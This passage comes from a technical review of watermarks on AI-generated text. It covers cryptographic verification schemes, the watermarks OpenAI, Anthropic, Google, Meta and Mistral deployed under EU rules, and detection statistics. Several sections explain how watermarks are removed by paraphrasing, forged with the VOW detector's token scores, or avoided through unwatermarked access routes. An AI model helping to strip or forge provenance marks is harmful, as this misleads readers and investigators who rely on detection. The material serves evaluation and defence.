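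They also report that the detector accepted no unwatermarked texts, even with θ set to 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the scoring. An unwatermarked text should match about half of the values by chance, so it should pass a threshold of 0.3 nearly always and a threshold of 0.5 about half the time. Something other than the described score must have rejected those texts.

The prototype also has only a placeholder for the cryptographic step that would let outsiders read the votes without being able to produce them. The tests therefore show that the voting method can tolerate edits, but not that the scheme is a secure public watermark. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone could compute the votes freely, an attacker could write text that matches an identifier already in the registry.

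### Checking a detector that stays secret

A provider can also keep its key secret and prove that it ran the detector correctly. Luan and colleagues describe a system called PVMark that does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret used in it. The text being checked is a public input to the proof, so PVMark doesn't suit a company that wants to check confidential documents.

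VOW hides the text as well. The provider first publishes a signed record that fixes the detection rule and commits the provider to a key without revealing it. The auditor then groups each token in the text with the two tokens before it and disguises each group mathematically before sending it to the provider. The provider applies its key to the disguised groups and returns the results with a proof that it used the key it committed to. The auditor removes the disguise, learns which tokens are green and runs the statistical test.

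Luan and colleagues prove that the service learns only how many groups the auditor sent. They also prove that the service can refuse to answer but can't feasibly make a false result pass the check. The auditor can give the text and a record of the exchange to a third party, who can confirm the result without contacting the provider.

VOW needs far less text than a hidden signature does. At a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000, it detected 93.6% of watermarked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200. For a 500-token text, the computation took 62 milliseconds, not counting network delays. The exchange transfers about 13.5 times as much data as the text itself.

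The cryptography guarantees an honest answer about the text the auditor has, but it can't restore a watermark that editing has removed. Luan and colleagues measure robustness empirically. After GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the watermarked texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. They recommend VOW only for relatively intact text.

Liu and colleagues' UPV also lets outsiders check a text, but its neural detector comes with no cryptographic proof. The schemes that do rely on cryptography differ in what they establish:

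| Scheme | What the proof establishes | Text needed | What is left to experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden signature (Fairoze and colleagues) | Outsiders can't forge a signed passage; it survives if a long run stays intact | About 1,000 tokens, or twice that for guaranteed survival | Writing quality; resistance to scattered edits |
| Robust signatures (Lin, Shahabi and Song) | Flagged text is close to something the model wrote | No practical figure | All practical performance |
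| *DHMARK* | A limit on false acceptance, if θ is well above 0.5 | Tested at 500 to 3,000 tokens | Resistance to edits; the public check itself |
| PVMark | The provider ran its secret detector correctly | Depends on the underlying watermark | Removal and forgery |
| VOW | The provider can't read the text or falsify the result | 200 tokens for 99.4% detection | Removal; forgery with the detector's help |

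Another weakness of VOW is that it shows the auditor the colour of every token, which amounts to revealing the token scores. Luan and colleagues tested an attack in which an outsider without the key used this information to write new text with a small open model. All 1,000 texts, each with 300 scored tokens, passed the detector as watermarked at a threshold of one in 100,000. The attack needed about 450 queries per text, and perplexity was only slightly higher than for ordinary watermarked text (5.7 compared with 5.2). The same attack succeeded on every text for a basic green-list scheme and on 90% for a variant with a longer window.

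The forgers in the study by Milis and colleagues had similar information but did worse, probably because they had to adapt existing human answers, while this outsider could write anything that suited the prompt. VOW's proofs still hold for the forged texts. The audit correctly reports a surplus of green tokens, but the surplus no longer shows that the provider's model wrote the text.

The disguise that protects an auditor's privacy also makes such an attack harder to notice, because the provider can't see that someone is trying out different words in the same text. But the provider can still see how often someone sends requests. An honest audit sends all the tokens of a text in one batch, while the forger had to wait for each answer before choosing the next query. Limiting separate requests would therefore slow this attack much more than it would inconvenience honest users.

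## What providers report about deployed watermarks

Google's Gemini already watermarked its text when the European Union's marking rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI then added watermarks to their products, and Meta and Mistral published new designs. The providers' announcements mostly cover long, unedited text, with few figures for edited text and almost nothing about attackers who adapt to the watermark.

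### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. As the United Nations University points out, the requirement covers audio, images, video and text, so Google has more kinds of output to mark than Anthropic. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible. The Act sets no detection rate, false positive rate or minimum text length, so it probably allows a watermark that a good paraphraser can remove. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

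The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*. A guide by TIMEWELL (2026) gives 2 December as the deadline for systems already on the market.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply. Anthropic reports that about 190 organisations signed it in July 2026. Under the Code's commitments, Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, a list that does not include members of the public.

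### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

Like Aaronson's scheme, textGrain preserves the model's probabilities on average over the keyed random numbers, but its key only partly determines each token. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the method. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks, fill a table that has one row per block with random-looking numbers, and select one column. It then chooses a block, favouring those with high numbers in that column, and draws a token from it with fresh randomness.

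A setting called β limits how much of the token's entropy the key may remove. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50% and fall in different blocks, and the table has two columns. With β at about 0.28, the software could give "grey" a probability of 80% under one column and 20% under the other, which still averages 50%. With β = 1 the column would determine the word, and with β = 0 there would be no watermark. A lower β gives users more varied answers when they repeat a prompt, but it leaves the detector less evidence.

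To check a text, the detector looks up the table entry for each token's block and converts it to a number Y that would be uniform between 0 and 1 in unwatermarked text. It then adds up −ln(1 − Y) across the tokens, as Aaronson's detector does.

OpenAI reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on psychology (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was "substantially lower" on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

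Doubling the length improves detection less than a simple calculation predicts. If scores were normally distributed and every text had the same entropy, a detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens would imply about 98% at 400. Texts probably differ in entropy, so some remain hard to detect even when they are longer.

### What the editing figures imply

OpenAI also tested the watermark after replacing some words with synonyms. Detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced, and to 17% when 25% were replaced.

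These percentages exaggerate how quickly the signal itself disappears. As an illustration, assume that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so that a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33:

| Words replaced | Texts detected | Implied mean score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3.73 | 100% |
| 10% | 66% | 2.74 | 73% |
| 25% | 17% | 1.37 | 37% |

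OpenAI did not publish the mean scores, and real scores vary more than this model allows, but the pattern fits the earlier formula for how much signal survives random edits. If the watermark at each position depended on two preceding tokens, 0.9³, or 73%, of the signal would survive the lighter edit and 0.75³, or 42%, would survive the heavier one. With three preceding tokens, 66% and 32% would survive. OpenAI's figures fall within or close to these ranges. Any watermark with a window of this length would lose a similar share of its signal, so the steep fall in detection can be explained without a weakness specific to textGrain.

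Longer texts would compensate for such edits, because the mean score grows with the square root of the length. In this illustration, a text would have to be nearly twice as long to restore 92% detection after the lighter edit, and more than seven times as long after the heavier one. Length therefore helps detection in a long report, but not in an essay of fixed length.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain can be harder to detect after editing than Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme. They assume that each edit replaces a watermarked token with one independent of the key. In their setup, a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens keeps the watermark, and the model's chance of not choosing its most likely token is about n^(−q). As n grows, reliable detection requires p + q < 1/2 for textGrain but only 2p + q < 1 for Gumbel-max.

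For example, suppose a model generates 10,000 tokens and picks something other than its most likely token about 2.5% of the time (q = 0.4). Ignoring constant factors, textGrain would be detectable if more than about 40% of the tokens kept the watermark, and Gumbel-max if more than about 6% did. textGrain is at a disadvantage because its table has a fixed number of columns. More columns would reduce the disadvantage, but a larger table takes more computation to fill and process for every token.

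The comparison assumes the best possible detector for each scheme. With the usual sum of token scores, Gumbel-max has the same limit as textGrain, so a provider would gain this advantage only by using a more sophisticated test. The proof does not show how the two compare in ordinary use, and it does not cover an adversary who chooses which words to replace.

### Avoiding textGrain without an attack

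OpenAI watermarks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. API customers anywhere can enable the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. Someone who wants unwatermarked text can therefore get it without a paraphraser, by using the API or by using ChatGPT outside the EU.

OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply to use the detector. It has kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The detector reports only whether it found the watermark, which limits what an attacker with access could learn from it.

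OpenAI also said it would open-source the technology and expand its technical report. The code was still not public later in the autumn, when Meta's researchers compared textGrain with their own watermark, so they had to build a version of textGrain themselves. In November, TIMEWELL could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual ChatGPT users.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to restrict watermarking to one region. Its August announcement concerned future models, but the list in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also includes many older ones, as far back as Claude Opus 3. API output carries the watermark too, so Claude's users have fewer ways to avoid a watermark than OpenAI's users do.

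Text from six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or either of two other sampling settings from its default. A lower temperature reduces entropy by making a model choose the most probable tokens more often, but Anthropic doesn't explain the cause of the problem.

Anthropic warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can make the watermark undetectable. Light editing probably won't remove it completely. But the company has not published a detection rate for any length of text, a false positive rate, a threshold or the effect of any specific edit. The organisations that use the detector may receive these figures privately. Without the figures, a university can't tell how much weight to give a positive result.

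Translation can make a watermark test misleading about who wrote a text. If a person writes a letter in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. If Claude writes the letter and another program translates it, the watermark is probably gone. Anthropic therefore describes a positive result as a sign that Claude may have processed the text, which doesn't establish who wrote it.

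### Evidence on SynthID-Text

Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, so tests of SynthID-Text are the best available guide to how Claude's watermark might perform. The strongest evidence in Google's *Nature* evaluation is about text quality. Besides the large Gemini trial, the evaluation included a side-by-side comparison in which human raters saw no difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

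Much of the evidence on removal comes from outside researchers. Li and colleagues found that plain rewriting by a language model defeated SynthID-Text, and Diaa and colleagues found that trained paraphrasers did too. Anthropic's settings may differ from those tested, but a different key or threshold would not make the watermark survive a complete rewording.

In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested SynthID-Text on unedited answers that Qwen3.5-9B wrote to questions from Reddit. They checked the first 200 tokens of each answer and used unwatermarked answers to set the detection thresholds for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

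They also measured what happens under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them together, and the software replaces the first token that fails the check. Many watermarks use a second key for these replacements, which splits the evidence:

| Watermark | Detected with ordinary generation | Detected with speculative decoding |
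|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain, Meta's version | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's own method of speculative decoding raised the figure for textGrain from 67% to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. How a provider runs its model can therefore matter more than which watermark it chooses, and a detection rate measured with ordinary generation may overstate detection in a product that uses speculative decoding.

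The table also supports OpenAI's statement, made without figures, that textGrain matched or exceeded its rivals. But Meta's detection rate of 89% at a false positive rate of 0.1% is higher than OpenAI's 80% at the much more lenient rate of 1%. The model, the questions and the strength of the watermark all differ, so neither figure can be used to predict the other.

### Meta's TextSeal and its successor

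TextSeal's random switching between two keys weakens detection, because the detector cannot determine which key produced a token and must average the scores under both. Suppose a token's score averages 1.5 under the right key, compared with 1 in unwatermarked text. Averaging it with the score under the other key halves the surplus from 0.5 to 0.25, while the standard deviation in unwatermarked text falls only from 1 to 0.71. The detector therefore needs twice as many tokens to detect the watermark as reliably as it would with a single key.

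TextSeal2 instead combines the two keys' numbers into one and mixes in some fresh randomness for variety. The detector can then score every token against the combined number. On 100-token answers, this raised the detection rate by 8 to 22 percentage points across three models. Meta could still publish one of the keys, but a detector with just that key caught only 67% of 200-token answers in one setting.

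Both versions are less reliable on text where the model has little choice of next token. On short programming problems, TextSeal2 detected 55% of answers at 256 tokens, compared with 46% for Meta's version of textGrain and 50% for SynthID-Text. On competition mathematics, with speculative decoding, it detected 41% even at 2,048 tokens. If people use a product mostly for code, reporting detection rates only for essays would be misleading.

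The original TextSeal paper covers mixed documents in more detail. In the earlier example of Aaronson's rule, 200 watermarked tokens scored seven standard deviations above chance. If someone pastes them into human text to make a 2,000-token document, the surplus stays the same but the noise grows, so the whole document scores only 2.2. TextSeal's detector therefore also tests shorter stretches. Sander and colleagues report that it still found the watermarked part with confidence when human text made the document ten times as long.

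This addresses a common way of using AI text, but not rewording. In the TextSeal2 tests, the new watermark survived random word substitutions better than TextSeal and about as well as textGrain, but paraphrasing by a language model removed almost every watermark. Ease of deployment has so far favoured the kind of watermark that paraphrasing removes. Sander and colleagues left watermarks embedded in sentence meaning out of the first TextSeal study because they need an additional encoder, which makes them harder to deploy.

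### Mistral's Keyrings and TextOrca

Mistral published its watermark on 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes the watermark, Keyrings, and its detector, TextOrca. Keyrings uses Aaronson's rule with several secret sets of keys and picks one set at random for each request, so repeated prompts can receive different answers. If the detector had to try 64 sets, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.0016% per set to keep the overall rate at 0.1%.

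TextOrca reports a conservative p-value, which should not understate how often unwatermarked text would score as high by chance. Mistral checked the method's guarantees with the proof assistant Lean. Earlier detectors often relied on approximations that failed on real text, so the proof removes one source of doubt about false positives. It doesn't cover how much of the watermark remains after rewriting.

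On 256-token outputs from Mistral's ML4 model, the system detected 91% to 95% of responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. It outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 on that model and on two Qwen models. Mistral also ran TextOrca on text watermarked with TextSeal and detected more of it than Meta's detector did. Part of the system's advantage may therefore come from the detector rather than from how Keyrings marks text.

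Meta and Mistral both compare watermarks at equal diversity, which they measure by how much the answers to a repeated prompt overlap. This makes the comparison of detection fair, because a watermark can always gain signal by making the answers more alike. The trade-off between detection and diversity matters to the provider and its users, but measuring it reveals little about how hard a watermark is to remove. Neither company's headline comparison includes an adaptive attacker. The closest test is a separate study by Milis and colleagues, in which the attackers planned for TextSeal's tampering test.

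### The published figures together

| Watermark | Method | Detection of unedited text | False positive rate | Editing tested | Adaptive attacker tested | Who may use the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's textGrain | Key removes a set share of entropy | 80% at 200 tokens; 95% at 400 | 1% | Synonyms for 10% and 25% of words | None reported | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
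| Claude's watermark | Version of SynthID-Text | Not published | Not published | No figures published | None reported | Organisations eligible under the EU Code; selected companies |
| Google's SynthID-Text | Tournament | 89% at 200 tokens, in Meta's test | 0.1% | Synonyms and paraphrasing, by outsiders | Trained paraphrasers, by outsiders | For the open release, whoever deploys it decides |
| Meta's TextSeal2 | Aaronson's rule with merged keys | 91% at 200 tokens | 0.1% | Random substitutions; paraphrasing | None in the comparison | Holders of the keys, one of which can be public |
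| Mistral's Keyrings | Aaronson's rule with hidden sets of keys | 91% to 95% at 256 tokens | 0.1% | None in the headline comparison | None in the headline comparison | Needs Mistral's secret keys |

The detection rates cannot be compared directly because the models, subjects and false positive rates differ. Hugging Face explains that anyone who deploys the open version of SynthID-Text trains a detector for their own settings and can keep the detector private. If one company's detector finds no watermark in a text, the text may still carry another company's watermark.

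### The case for a fragile watermark

The providers argue that a watermark gives readers and investigators useful information about text that nobody has tried to disguise. They do not claim that their watermarks stop a determined attacker. Anthropic adds that if someone replaces every word, it is arguable whether the result is still AI-generated. This defence is weak when another language model replaces the words, because the result is then as much AI text as the original.

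According to OpenAI's figures, the detector, at a false positive rate of 1%, is 92 times as likely to flag an unedited watermarked text as an unwatermarked one. It is still 17 times as likely to do so after synonyms have replaced a quarter of the words, so a positive result remains informative even when the detector misses most edited texts. A negative result on an edited text is almost worthless, since the detector leaves 83% of the edited watermarked texts and 99% of the unwatermarked ones unflagged.

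Watermarks also have uses that don't depend on catching individual writers. Meta proposes using them to keep a model's own output out of its training data and to find out whether a competitor has trained on that output. Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text inherits a detectable trace. *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) reports that researchers at ETH Zürich removed watermarks with about 85% success and forged them with about 80%. One of the researchers, Nikola Jovanović, still considered watermarks the most promising way to detect AI text.

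### The case against relying on one

Critics mostly worry about how people will use the results. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a false positive rate of even 1% is probably too high for education or spam detection. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 carry a watermark. At OpenAI's rates for unedited text, the detector would flag 46 of those and about ten of the others, so roughly one flagged student in six would be innocent. If the 50 students had each replaced a quarter of their words with synonyms, the detector would catch only eight or nine of them, and more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

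A correct detection can also lead to an unfair accusation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude only to tidy, translate or format their own drafts could produce documents that carry an AI mark. The risk is greatest for translation, since proofread text carries little of the watermark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI worried that an earlier watermark, which it had developed but not released, would affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a second language. OpenAI also called that watermark "trivial" to bypass.

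Limiting access to the detector reduces these harms, but it also prevents ordinary readers from checking texts themselves. The watermarks are then most useful to investigators and researchers who examine many texts and can look for other evidence.

Even those users need to know how much people edit the text. Suppose a researcher's detector flags 9% of posts from a website. With a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 92%, about 9% of the posts came from the watermarked model. If people typically change a quarter of the words, the detection rate is 17%, and the same result means that about half of the posts came from the model. No provider has published figures on how heavily its users edit text before posting it.
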